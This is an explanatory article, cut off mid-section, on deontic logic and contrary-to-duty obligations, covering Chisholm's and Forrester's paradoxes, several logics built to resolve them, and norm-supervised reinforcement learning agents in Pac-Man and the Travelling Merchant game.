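# Deontic logic, contrary-to-duty obligations and normative supervisors for learning agents

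## Norms, learning agents and the two test games

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. For example, a courier firm may tell its drivers not to damage a parcel, but to report the damage if they do. The duty to report is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that comes into force when someone violates another obligation, called the primary obligation. Here the primary obligation is not to damage the parcel. Everyday pairs of rules like this turned out to be hard to write in a formal logic, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed with a puzzle in 1963, twelve years after Georg Henrik von Wright published the first plausible system of deontic logic.

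The difficulty now also arises in engineering. Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error to maximize numerical rewards, so an agent tends to learn to break a rule if doing so earns more reward. Researchers, many of them working with Emery Neufeld and Agata Ciabattoni at TU Wien in Vienna, have therefore tried to make such agents follow explicitly written norms. One of their tools is a supervisor, a program that uses a theorem prover to check the agent's possible actions against the norms. They have mostly tested their methods in two small games, Pac-Man and the Travelling Merchant.

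### Norms and constraints

Engineers usually keep a learning agent safe with constraints, which only describe the allowed behaviour. If the constraint is "no parcel is ever damaged", then once a driver has damaged a parcel, nothing he does later can make the day comply. The constraint doesn't specify what the driver should do for the rest of the day.

The firm's instruction works differently. A driver who drops a parcel has broken it, but it still forbids dropping the others. The breach also creates a new duty. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) write in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that norms define ideal behaviour, which may differ from actual behaviour. An agent can violate a norm, and one norm can trigger or override another. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the same group's work, gives an example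 from driving. A car must always keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind. A second rule applies only when the first is broken: if the vehicle behind comes closer than that, the car should slow down to open up more space in front.

### Kinds of norm

Logicians write O(p) for "p is obligatory" and F(p) for "p is forbidden". They usually treat a prohibition as an obligation to the contrary, so F(p) means the same as O(¬p), where ¬ stands for "not".

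Permission can be weak or strong. An action is weakly permitted when no norm in force forbids it. The courier firm has no rule about whistling, so drivers may whistle. A strong permission is an explicit exception to a prohibition. Suppose the firm forbids drivers to open parcels, but adds a rule that a driver may open one when a customs officer asks. The added rule is a strong permission, and it has an effect only because the prohibition exists. The prohibition must also admit exceptions. If the ban were absolute, the driver would have to refuse the customs officer. Nobody can violate a permission of either kind, since a driver who declines to whistle has done nothing wrong.

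Most norms are conditional. The notation O(p|q) reads "p is obligatory given q", and F(p|q) works in the same way for prohibitions. For a norm that applies always, the condition is the symbol ⊤, which stands for something that is true whatever happens. The courier's two instructions then become:

F(damage | ⊤)

O(report | damage)

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a situation as violating a norm of the form O(p|q) if q is true in it and p is not. A driver who has damaged nothing therefore cannot violate the duty to report, and counts as complying with it without doing anything.

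Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms. Constitutive norms have the form "X counts as Y in context C", written C(X, Y|C), and connect plain facts to the terms used in rules. The philosopher John Searle called the plain facts "brute facts" and those that depend on human institutions "institutional facts". Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, gives the example of a hospital rule against violating patient privacy. The rule does not mention files, so the fact that somebody opened a certain file does not by itself conflict with it. Concluding that a violation has happened requires a constitutive norm under which opening that file counts as violating patient privacy. A program that checks each regulative norm separately against the brute facts can therefore miss a violation.

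An agent's norm base consists of the norms it is subject to, of both kinds, and any rules for settling conflicts among them.

### How the agents learn

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number attached to each state and action. To work with norms, researchers add a labelling function that gives each state the basic propositions that are true in it. A state in the Travelling Merchant might have the labels "at_danger", "attacked" and "has_ore". The p and q in O(p|q) refer to these labels.

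Many norms concern what an agent does in a state, which labels on states leave out. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, therefore label pairs of a state and an action. In a game, the program provides the labels. Outside games, someone has to produce them, and Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, concede that it would be a strong assumption in many real problems to take them as given. They suggest that a separate technique, such as object detection in images, could supply them.

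A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Penalties are discounted in the same way. With γ = 0.9, a typical choice, 50 points two steps away count as 40.5 now, and 100 points ten steps away count as about 34.9.

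The agents in these studies mostly learn by Q-learning or a variant of it. For each state s and action a the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted total reward it will collect if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. It starts with poor estimates, tries things out, and corrects the estimate after every step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

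Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose a merchant stands at a rock, and its estimate for extracting ore is 20. It extracts the ore, receives 50 points, and finds itself in a state where the best action has an estimate of 100. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 the new estimate is

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (50 + 0.9 × 100) = 10 + 70 = 80.

If the same thing happens again and nothing else has changed, the estimate moves to 110, then to 125, and gradually approaches 140. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers call the method model-free because it does not need the transition probabilities. The program can store the estimates in a table for small games, but has to approximate them for larger ones, for instance with a weighted sum of features of the situation or with a neural network.

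In a Markov decision process, the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. A penalty for failing to report damage therefore works only if the current state includes a record of the damage.

### Pac-Man and the vegan norm

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player moves the title character through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding ghosts. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses a version developed for teaching at the University of California, Berkeley. The maze measures 20 by 11 cells and holds 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which move at random. Pac-Man has five actions: north, south, east, west and stop. It wins by eating every food pellet and loses if a ghost catches it.

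When Pac-Man eats one of the two larger "power pellets", the ghosts become scared for a while and he can eat them. In the version described in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), the scared state lasts 40 frames and the ghosts move at half speed. The scoring is as follows.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a food pellet | +10 |
| Winning the game | +500 |
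| Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Each move | −1 |
| Being caught by a ghost | −500 |

The 2018 work is also where the ban on eating ghosts comes from. There the agent never received the ban as a rule and had to pick it up from examples of play. Neufeld and colleagues turned it into an explicit norm and called the result "vegan" Pac-Man:

F(eat_ghost | ⊤)

The norm conflicts directly with the reward. The best possible score in the 2022 maze is 2170, or 1370 without eating ghosts. The 800-point difference comes from eating four ghosts, two for each power pellet, so a perfect player gives up more than a third of its score by complying.

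Pac-Man's only actions are moving and stopping, and it eats a scared ghost when the two end up in the same cell. So the norm base needs constitutive norms to define which moves count as eating. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within reach of the cell to the north. Because the ghost's next move is uncertain, Neufeld and colleagues cautiously count any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as eating it. The agent is therefore held to a somewhat stricter norm than the one in the formula.

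A "vegetarian" variant protects only one of the ghosts. In the 2022 version this is the blue ghost, and *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) explains that the orange ghost "would be cheese". Eating the orange ghost is weakly permitted in that version because no norm mentions it. The 2026 version by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler keeps the general ban on eating ghosts but adds a strong permission to eat the blue one, so the orange ghost is protected instead. It also uses a smaller maze, 5 by 18 cells with 55 food pellets and a top score of 1795, so its scores cannot be compared directly with the older ones.

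### The Travelling Merchant and the pacifist norms

Vegan Pac-Man has a single prohibition and no contrary-to-duty obligation. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni designed the Travelling Merchant in 2022 to include one. The agent is a merchant that must cross a forest, drawn as a grid of cells, from its home to a market on the other side. On the way it can gather wood from trees and ore from rocks. In the original rules, the merchant does this with two actions in the same cell. "Extract" turns the tree into wood or the rock into ore, and "pickup" puts it into the merchant's inventory. The merchant earns reward for gathering resources and for delivering them at the market. Later versions drop the separate pickup action and punish the merchant for unloading its goods anywhere but at the market.

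Some cells are dangerous, and bandits attack the merchant there. It then has three options:

- It can fight, which ends the attack and lets it keep its goods.
- It can unload its inventory and hand it to the bandits, which also ends the attack.
- It can try to escape. In principle this succeeds now and then, but the experiments set the chance of failure to 1, so the attack continues and the merchant takes damage.

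Nothing in the reward speaks against fighting. A merchant that cares only about profit has every reason to prefer it to unloading.

The "pacifist" norm base asks for something else. In the form that Neufeld gives it, there are three norms:

F(at_danger | ⊤)

O(negotiate | at_danger and attacked)

C(unload, negotiate | attacked)

The merchant must stay out of dangerous cells. If it is in one and under attack, it must negotiate, and unloading its goods counts as negotiating. The prohibition is the primary obligation, and the duty to negotiate is the contrary-to-duty obligation. In the 2022 version, the duty to negotiate applied in any dangerous cell, even if the merchant was not under attack. The restraining-bolt papers of 2024 and 2025 omit the constitutive norm that unloading counts as negotiating and require unloading itself.

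The merchant cannot get from its home to the market without passing through one dangerous area, so it breaks the prohibition at least once whenever it makes the journey. It can walk around a second dangerous area further on, but the route through that area offers more resources.

The merchant could avoid ever breaking the prohibition by staying at home, so the designers had to prevent this. The original rules only stop the merchant from immediately returning to the cell it just left. Neufeld's 2024 version requires every move to bring the merchant closer to the market, and Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan enable a similar option when they test the contrary-to-duty norm.

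The pacifist merchant should therefore unload its goods in the dangerous area it cannot avoid, then take the poorer route around the other one. An agent that fights at the unavoidable crossing violates the contrary-to-duty obligation. One that hands over its goods there but later walks into the avoidable area has treated the prohibition as void after a single breach.

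## Chisholm's paradox and the failure of standard deontic logic

The courier firm's second instruction, O(report | damage), has a bar between the duty and its condition. The logicians of the 1950s used only the plain O(p), and built conditional duties from it with the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic. Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic, the best-known system of this kind, has no acceptable way to write a contrary-to-duty obligation.

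### Obligation as truth in all ideal worlds

Standard deontic logic explains obligation using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The ideal worlds relative to a world w are those in which everyone meets all the obligations in force in w. O(p), read as "p is obligatory", is true in w if p is true in every one of these ideal worlds. P(p), read as "p is permitted", is short for ¬O(¬p), so it is true in w if p is true in at least one of them.

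Suppose no parcel is damaged in any of the courier firm's ideal worlds. Then O(¬damage) is true, even on a day when a driver damages one. The logic can therefore express a violation, since O(¬damage) and damage can be true together. The difficulty arises only in expressing what the driver should do after the damage.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the system adds two axioms and one rule to propositional logic:

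- **Axiom K:** O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, its "then" part is obligatory too.
- **Axiom D:** O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is obligatory if its opposite is.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is O(p).

The arrow is the material conditional, so p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore true whenever p is false, and much of what follows depends on this.

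Both axioms fit the picture of ideal worlds. If p → q and p are true in all of them, so is q, which gives K. D holds because the logic assumes that there is always at least one ideal world, and p and ¬p cannot both be true in it. Necessitation is odder because it makes "it rains or it doesn't rain" obligatory. Von Wright rejected that result in 1951, but later logicians mostly tolerated it for convenience.

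K and necessitation together imply that obligations are closed under logical consequence, meaning that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If q follows logically from p, then p → q is a theorem, so necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives O(p) → O(q). This is often the desired result. For example, a driver who must both report and photograph the damage must report it.

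The closure rule gives strange results in other cases. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that, under this rule, if I ought to mail a letter, then I ought to mail it or burn it. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, trace such objections back to the twelfth century, when Peter of Poitiers observed that nobody can repent of a sin without being guilty of one, yet a sinner who wills to repent does not will to be guilty. Replacing "wills" with "ought" turns this into a counterexample to the closure rule.

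### Chisholm's four sentences

In his four-page article, Chisholm wanted to rule out one of the two obvious ways of writing a contrary-to-duty obligation, because the logician Arthur Prior had already ruled out the other. He did not set out to present a paradox, as Ostalé García (2014) explains in *Sellars y los imperativos contrarios al deber*.

Prior criticized the form O(p → q), which puts the whole conditional inside the obligation. In this form, a thief's duty to return what he stole is written O(steal → return). Stealing is forbidden, so O(¬steal) is true. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so ¬steal implies steal → return. By the closure rule, O(steal → return) then follows from the ban on stealing alone. O(steal → ¬return) follows in the same way. No one steals in the ideal worlds, so those worlds don't determine what a thief should do.

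Prior suggested that p → O(q) might be better, with only the "then" part inside the obligation. Chisholm tested this form on four sentences about a man whose neighbours need help:

1. It ought to be that he goes to help them.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 3 is the contrary-to-duty obligation, and the duty to go is its primary obligation. The four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. A faithful translation into logic should preserve both properties.

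The most direct translation follows the English. "It ought to be" stands before the "if" in sentence 2, so the obligation covers the whole conditional. In sentence 3 "ought" comes after the "if". The contradiction then takes ten lines:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(go) | Sentence 1 |
| 2 | O(go → tell) | Sentence 2 |
| 3 | ¬go → O(¬tell) | Sentence 3 |
| 4 | ¬go | Sentence 4 |
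| 5 | O(go → tell) → (O(go) → O(tell)) | Axiom K |
| 6 | O(go) → O(tell) | From 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O(tell) | From 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O(¬tell) | From 4 and 3 |
| 9 | O(tell) → ¬O(¬tell) | Axiom D |
| 10 | ¬O(¬tell) | From 7 and 9 |

Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other. Chisholm concluded that most recent deontic logics "cannot be applied to situations in which we wish to assert such imperatives".

### The other translations

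Translating the sentences differently does not resolve the paradox. Each of the two conditionals can be written in two ways, which makes four combinations. One is inconsistent, and the other three are consistent but make some of the sentences redundant.

| "If he goes, he tells them" | "If he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | The four sentences contradict each other |
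| O(go → tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| go → O(tell) | ¬go → O(¬tell) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| go → O(tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Both of these happen |

Prior's problem returns if sentence 3 is formalized as O(¬go → ¬tell). The formula go logically implies ¬go → ¬tell, so the closure rule derives O(¬go → ¬tell) from O(go). It also derives O(¬go → tell) in the same way. The man's duty to go would then be enough to establish both that he must not say he is coming if he stays at home and that he must say so if he stays at home.

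The problem with writing sentence 2 as go → O(tell) is that a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. Since the man does not go, it follows that if he goes he ought to tell his neighbours, and also that if he goes he ought to set fire to their barn.

Writing both conditionals with the obligation only in the "then" part preserves consistency, but it leaves the redundancy and a further problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates this problem with a broken promise. On Monday you promise to help a friend on Friday. If you fail to, you ought to apologise when you see her on Saturday. You do fail. O(keep) and O(apologise) are then both true, and standard deontic logic lets us combine them into O(keep ∧ apologise), where ∧ means "and". So you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it. This conclusion, which logicians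 call the pragmatic oddity, isn't a contradiction, but nobody would draw it from the story.

Almost all logicians now agree with Chisholm that no combination of a one-place O with the material conditional will express sentence 3, but they still disagree about what to use instead.

### Two kinds of detachment

The contradiction arises from two ways of deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. Here O(p|q) again stands for a conditional obligation, with no assumption about how the formula is built.

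- **Factual detachment:** from q and O(p|q), infer O(p).
- **Deontic detachment:** from O(q) and O(p|q), infer O(p).

Factual detachment produced line 8 of the derivation, that the man ought not to tell, from the fact that he does not go. Deontic detachment produced line 7, that he ought to tell, from his duty to go. A conditional duty translated as q → O(p) allows only factual detachment, while one translated as O(q → p) allows only deontic detachment. Chisholm's most natural translation uses a different form for each conditional, so it allows both inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* points out that changing the notation does not help by itself. Any logic that accepts both inferences without restriction will imply that the man ought to tell and ought not to tell.

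Many logicians therefore chose between factual and deontic detachment. Those who keep factual detachment argue that sentence 2 only describes what should happen if all goes well, so it gives the man no reason to telephone when he isn't going. Those who keep deontic detachment reply that a person cannot escape a duty by breaking another one. If he must go and must announce it, both duties stand, whatever he has decided.

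Under the second position, a courier who has just dropped a parcel can never detach the duty to report the damage from the fact that the parcel is damaged. It is then hard to see how the rule helps him work out whether he has to report it. In *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (1983), Loewer and Belzer concluded that the conditional operators proposed by each side captured only part of the idea of obligation.

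The conflict cannot be resolved by saying that the duty to tell lapses once the man has failed to go, because people usually announce a visit before they set out, so the duty to tell falls due first. In 1996 the computer scientists Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot found a version with no actions or sequence of events. It has four premises: There ought to be no dogs in a neighbourhood. It ought to be that if there are no dogs, there are no warning signs. If there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. There are dogs. By the same derivation, there ought to be signs and there ought not to be.

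### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester published a shorter puzzle in 1984 that makes trouble for factual detachment. It needs only one conditional:

1. Smith ought not to kill Jones.
2. If Smith kills Jones, he ought to kill him gently.
3. Smith kills Jones.

The translation puts the obligation on the "then" part of the conditional, the form Prior preferred. Here "gently" is short for "Smith kills Jones gently".

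| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(¬kill) | Sentence 1 |
| 2 | kill → O(gently) | Sentence 2 |
| 3 | kill | Sentence 3 |
| 4 | O(gently) | From 2 and 3 |
| 5 | gently → kill | Nobody can kill gently without killing |
| 6 | O(gently) → O(kill) | Closure rule, from 5 |
| 7 | O(kill) | From 4 and 6 |
| 8 | ¬O(¬kill) | Axiom D, from 7 |

Line 8 contradicts line 1, but the problem already appears in line 7, which gives Smith a duty to kill Jones purely because he is going to. Giving up axiom D would remove the formal contradiction but leave that duty in place. Hilpinen and McNamara therefore reject this solution. Smith has no duty to kill Jones, so he does not face conflicting duties.

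Forrester's derivation uses the closure rule at line 6 to get from a duty to kill gently to a duty to kill, whereas Chisholm's uses only K, D and modus ponens. But Forrester's puzzle has no counterpart to "if he goes, he tells them", so it yields a contradiction even under the translation that avoided one in Chisholm's case, with both conditionals in Prior's form.

The merchant's pacifist norms can produce the same result. The merchant must stay out of dangerous cells, and must negotiate if it is attacked in one. Suppose we add, as a law of the game, that it can negotiate only in a dangerous cell. Then once it is attacked, it ought to negotiate, so by the closure rule it ought to be in a dangerous cell.

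A common response to Forrester is that he mistook the scope of the obligation, or how much of the sentence O covers. One version, given in Robinson's *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* (1986), puts the whole conditional inside O, so that it is obligatory that, if Smith murders Jones, he murders him gently. Written O(kill → gently), the premise no longer yields O(gently) from the fact that Smith kills. But the premise is then empty, because it already follows from O(¬kill) for the reason Prior gave. So does O(kill → ¬gently), the obligation that, if Smith kills, he kills cruelly.

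Sinnott-Armstrong (1985), in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, instead located the ambiguity in the scope of "ought". "Smith ought to kill Jones gently" can mean that Smith ought to bring about a gentle killing, or that there is a killing and it ought to be gentle. On the second reading, only the gentleness is obligatory. The killing is a fact outside the scope of O, so the closure rule cannot derive an obligation to kill Jones.

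This is a good account of what the English sentence means, but a weaker defence of standard deontic logic. The smallest units in the logic's language are whole sentences such as "Smith kills Jones gently", so it cannot separate the act from its manner without adding a way to represent events. Even then, the gentleness would be obligatory only if the killing were gentle in every ideal world, and Smith does not kill Jones in those worlds. The event either does not occur there or occurs without being a killing. The reply also does not address Chisholm's puzzle, because that puzzle involves no adverbs and no closure rule.

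The philosopher Lou Goble also criticised the scope solution, and argued in 1991 for giving up the closure rule. This blocks line 6, but the logic may then lose the harmless inference from "report the damage and photograph it" to "report the damage". Because the rule follows from K and necessitation, one of them must be given up too, and if K is kept, Chisholm's contradiction remains. Many other solutions have been proposed. Joaquin, in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, argues that the puzzle is just badly formulated. The title recalls the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, who in 1985 called the puzzle the deepest paradox in the field.

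### Conflicting norms

Axiom D causes trouble even when nobody has broken a norm. Suppose I promise one friend that I will meet Jones this afternoon, and another that I won't. People sometimes make such promises, and then have two obligations that they cannot both fulfil. Standard deontic logic represents these as O(meet) and O(¬meet), which contradict each other under axiom D. So the logic cannot describe a person with conflicting obligations, let alone help to decide between them.

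Conflicts can also be indirect. In a case that goes back to Plato, I have promised to meet you for lunch at noon, but at noon my child is choking and I have to rush to the hospital. Going to lunch rules out going to the hospital. If we add this to the logic as a law, the closure rule takes us from O(lunch) to O(¬hospital), which contradicts O(hospital). Everyone agrees that the child comes before the promise, but standard deontic logic cannot rank obligations or let one override another, because it rules out conflicts between obligations.

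The obvious repair, dropping only axiom D, fails because a single conflict then makes everything obligatory, a problem known as deontic explosion (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012). Let q be any sentence, for instance "I burn the letter". By propositional logic, meet implies ¬meet → q. The closure rule turns O(meet) into O(¬meet → q), and axiom K combines this with O(¬meet) to give O(q). No world can satisfy both promises, so there are no ideal worlds, and "true in every ideal world" holds trivially of every sentence, just as "every unicorn is blue" is trivially true because there are no unicorns.

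Standard deontic logic also fails to handle exceptions. The 2026 norm base for Pac-Man forbids eating ghosts but gives a strong permission to eat the blue one. In standard deontic logic the ban is O(¬eat_ghost). Not eating any ghost implies not eating the blue one, so the closure rule gives O(¬eat_blue). But the permission P(eat_blue) is by definition ¬O(¬eat_blue), so the two norms contradict each other. Dropping axiom D would not help, because the derivation never uses it.

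## Logics built to handle contrary-to-duty obligations

Standard deontic logic divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal but does not rank the non-ideal ones. So it cannot express that a man who fails to make an obligatory visit behaves better if he has not said he is coming. Logicians have tried several ways of adding such a ranking, and each has drawbacks.

### Ranking the worlds

Bengt Hansson in 1969 and David Lewis in 1974 replaced the two classes of worlds with a ranking from better to worse. In their approach, O(p|q) is true if q is possible and p is true in all the best worlds where q is true. Plain O(p) is short for O(p|⊤), which means that p is true in all the best worlds overall, as in standard deontic logic.

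Chisholm's story needs four worlds:

| World | He goes | He tells them | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | 1 (best) |
| w2 | yes | no | 2 |
| w3 | no | no | 3 |
| w4 | no | yes | 4 (worst) |

Let w3 be the actual world. All four sentences are then true:

1. O(go) is true because he goes in w1, the best world.
2. O(tell|go) is true because w1 is the best world in which he goes, and he tells them there.
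3. O(¬tell|¬go) is true because w3 is the best world in which he doesn't go, and he doesn't tell them there.
4. ¬go is true in w3.

The sentences are also independent. Swapping the ranks of w3 and w4 makes only sentence 3 false, and swapping those of w1 and w2 makes only sentence 2 false.

Factual detachment fails in this logic. The man does not go, and O(¬tell|¬go) is true, but O(¬tell) is false because he tells his neighbours in w1. The ranking does not depend on which world is actual. Deontic detachment still holds, so O(tell) follows even though he stays at home.

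Prakken and Sergot point out in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* that a weaker form of factual detachment still holds. If q is true in every world that is still possible, then O(p|q) implies O(p). For example, once w1 and w2 are no longer possible, w3 is the best world left and the man ought not to tell. His decision to stay at home does not rule out w1 and w2, since he could still change his mind. But once he cannot go, O(go) becomes false, because he goes in none of the remaining worlds.

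The ranking also makes the gentle murder example consistent. O(¬kill) and O(gently|kill) concern different sets of worlds, and the closure rule yields only O(kill|kill). Critics have often treated the general principle O(q|q) as a fatal flaw. Prakken and Sergot reply that it only means that q is true in the best q-worlds, and that nobody could violate it without making q both true and false. They take O(p|q) to describe what is best from the point of view of someone who takes q for granted, which differs from an ordinary conditional duty. In their dog-and-sign puzzle, they therefore use O(sign|dog) for the contrary-to-duty rule, but formalize "if there is no dog, there must be no sign" with a different conditional that allows factual detachment.

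A second weakness is that the ranking is too permissive. Suppose a holiday park has three regulations with no exceptions: there must be no dog, there must be a sign if there is a dog, and there must be no sign. A ranking can satisfy all three by placing worlds with neither a dog nor a sign at the top and, among worlds with a dog, placing those with a sign above those without. Prakken and Sergot think the regulations are inconsistent on a natural reading, because a rule for dog owners should still be consistent with the ban on signs.

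They first tried ranking worlds by the obligations violated in them, with obligations for more ideal situations taking priority. This made the three regulations inconsistent, but it also made the gentle murder example inconsistent, because a ban on killing implies a ban on killing gently, which clashed with the duty to kill gently. They therefore suggested that only explicitly stated obligations should affect the ranking. "No dogs" and "if there is a dog, it must be a poodle" are then consistent, although the first implies that there must be no poodles. Adding "no poodles" as an explicit regulation makes the set inconsistent. Under this proposal, two sets of norms with the same logical consequences can behave differently, so the logic needs a list of the norms as written.

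### Adding time

In the early 1980s Lennart Åqvist and Jaap Hoepelman, and separately Job van Eck, attached times to obligations. In their logics the possible futures branch. At each moment only the worlds that share the actual past are accessible, and the ideal worlds are the best of these.

This suits the broken promise example from the previous section. By Saturday every accessible future contains the broken promise, so the weak form of factual detachment applies and you ought to apologise. The duty to keep the promise held only on Friday, so the two duties never hold at the same time and the pragmatic oddity does not arise. The courier's duty to report damage works the same way, because the damage is in the past by the time he has to report it.

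Chisholm's own example fits less well, because the man has to announce the visit before he makes it. While he can still telephone, he can also still go, so he ought to go and to say he is coming. Once he can no longer go, it is too late to decide whether to telephone, so the duty not to say he is coming never takes effect while he can still act on it.

In other cases, no time passes between breaking the first duty and meeting or breaking the second. Prakken and Sergot imagine regulations for a holiday cottage under which there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. The fence is there and has its colour at the same moment. The gentle murder has the same structure, since Smith kills Jones and does so gently in a single act. As long as the killing is avoidable, the duty to do it gently cannot be detached, and once it is unavoidable, whether Smith kills gently is already settled.

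They also found a gap in the cases that do involve time. Suppose I ought to go to a neighbour's birthday party and, later, to pay my taxes. Once I miss the party, none of the previously ideal futures is still accessible, so the logic needs a new set of ideal futures. Nothing in the tree guarantees that I pay my taxes in them. Similarly, a merchant that has crossed a dangerous area it couldn't avoid may go on to enter one it could have avoided.

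### Ideal and actual duties

José Carmo and Andrew Jones have worked since 1997 on a logic with separate operators for what a person ideally ought to do and what he actually ought to do. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, set out its semantics. Each world has a set of potential versions, which are the ways things could have gone, and a smaller set of actual versions, which are the ways things can still go. A function called ob takes any set of worlds as a context and returns the propositions that are obligatory in it. There are three kinds of obligation:

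- **Conditional:** O(p|q) is true if p is obligatory in the context of all q-worlds.
- **Actual:** p is obligatory in the context of the actual versions, and false in at least one of them.
- **Ideal:** p is obligatory in the context of the potential versions, and false in at least one of them.

The requirement that p be false somewhere means that nobody has an actual or ideal duty to do what is bound to happen anyway.

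Suppose Chisholm's man has firmly decided not to go. The actual versions of his world are then w3 and w4, and the potential versions are all four worlds. He has an ideal obligation to go and to tell his neighbours, and an actual obligation not to tell them. These obligations don't contradict each other because they use different operators. As *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) notes, Carmo and Jones thereby keep limited versions of both factual and deontic detachment.

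This logic also covers the fence example, because a firm decision can be enough to settle what happens. An owner determined to have a fence ideally ought to have none but actually ought to have a white one. Prakken and Sergot object to singling out one duty as the actual one. The owner of a white fence is still violating the ban and can be fined for it, so both duties apply to him.

Benzmüller and colleagues describe the system as immune to the well-known contrary-to-duty paradoxes, and translated it into higher-order logic so that existing theorem provers could use it. But the conditions that Carmo and Jones placed on ob cause a new problem, as Kjos-Hanssen (2020), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proved. He needs only three of them:

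- **(b)** Whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on the worlds in that context.
- **(d)** If p is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either p is true or the narrower context does not obtain.
- **(e)** An obligation still holds in a narrower context if it is still possible to fulfil it there.

Each sounds reasonable. Now take the courier firm's ban on damage, and let whistling have nothing to do with parcels.

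1. It is obligatory that nothing is damaged.
2. By (e), this is still obligatory in the narrower context "nothing is damaged or the driver doesn't whistle".
3. By (d), it is obligatory overall that nothing is damaged or the driver whistles.
4. By (e), this is still obligatory in the context where something is damaged.
5. By (b), only whistling can satisfy it there, so whistling is obligatory given damage.

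A driver who damages a parcel must therefore whistle, and by the same proof he must also not whistle. Carmo and Jones had already weakened another condition, about combining obligations, in response to an earlier argument by Kjos-Hanssen, but this proof doesn't use that condition.

They published a revised system in 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a milder version of the same fault in it. Suppose a student who gets an A or a B ought to get the A, and one who gets a C or a D ought to get the C. In both contexts the grade ought to be "A or C". The revised system lets us merge the contexts, so the grade ought to be A or C when all four grades are possible. If an A is then ruled out, the obligation can still be fulfilled, so it remains in force, and the student ought to get a C even though a B is available.

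Kjos-Hanssen also classified every finite model of the full 1997 system. Apart from trivial cases, each has a single forbidden world and no obligation except to avoid it. Kjos-Hanssen checked these results in the proof assistant Lean. Chisholm's story has more than one forbidden world, because the duty to go rules out both w3 and w4. The 1997 system therefore cannot represent the example it was meant to solve.

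### Norms as rules

It is odd to ask whether an instruction such as "Report the damage" is true. In 2000 David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic, which treats norms as rules without truth values. They write a norm as a pair (q, p), meaning that if q is in the input, p goes into the output. The input contains the facts and the output contains what ought to be the case. Chisholm's norms become (⊤, go), (go, tell) and (¬go, ¬tell), and the input is ¬go.

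In the simplest version of the logic, the first and third rules apply, and the output contains go and ¬tell. The second rule doesn't apply because go is not in the input. Another version feeds the output back in as input, which amounts to deontic detachment. The second rule then adds tell to the output, which contradicts ¬tell.

Makinson and van der Torre added constraints in 2001 to deal with such cases. The logic now uses only the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the input. Here it must discard (⊤, go), since the man is not going. The other two rules give ¬tell, even if outputs are fed back in.

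So factual detachment works, and the man learns what to do. But the output no longer includes the duty to go, so we must also look at the unconstrained output to find out that he has broken it. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) point out in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* that input/output logic also has no norms about norms, such as "if drinking is forbidden, smoking must be forbidden too", and that it handles cases where the same action is both obligatory and forbidden poorly.

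### Anderson's reduction

Alan Ross Anderson took a different route in the 1950s, and defined obligation using only necessity and a special constant V, which can be read as "there has been a violation". With □ for "necessarily", the definition is

O(p) = □(¬p → V)

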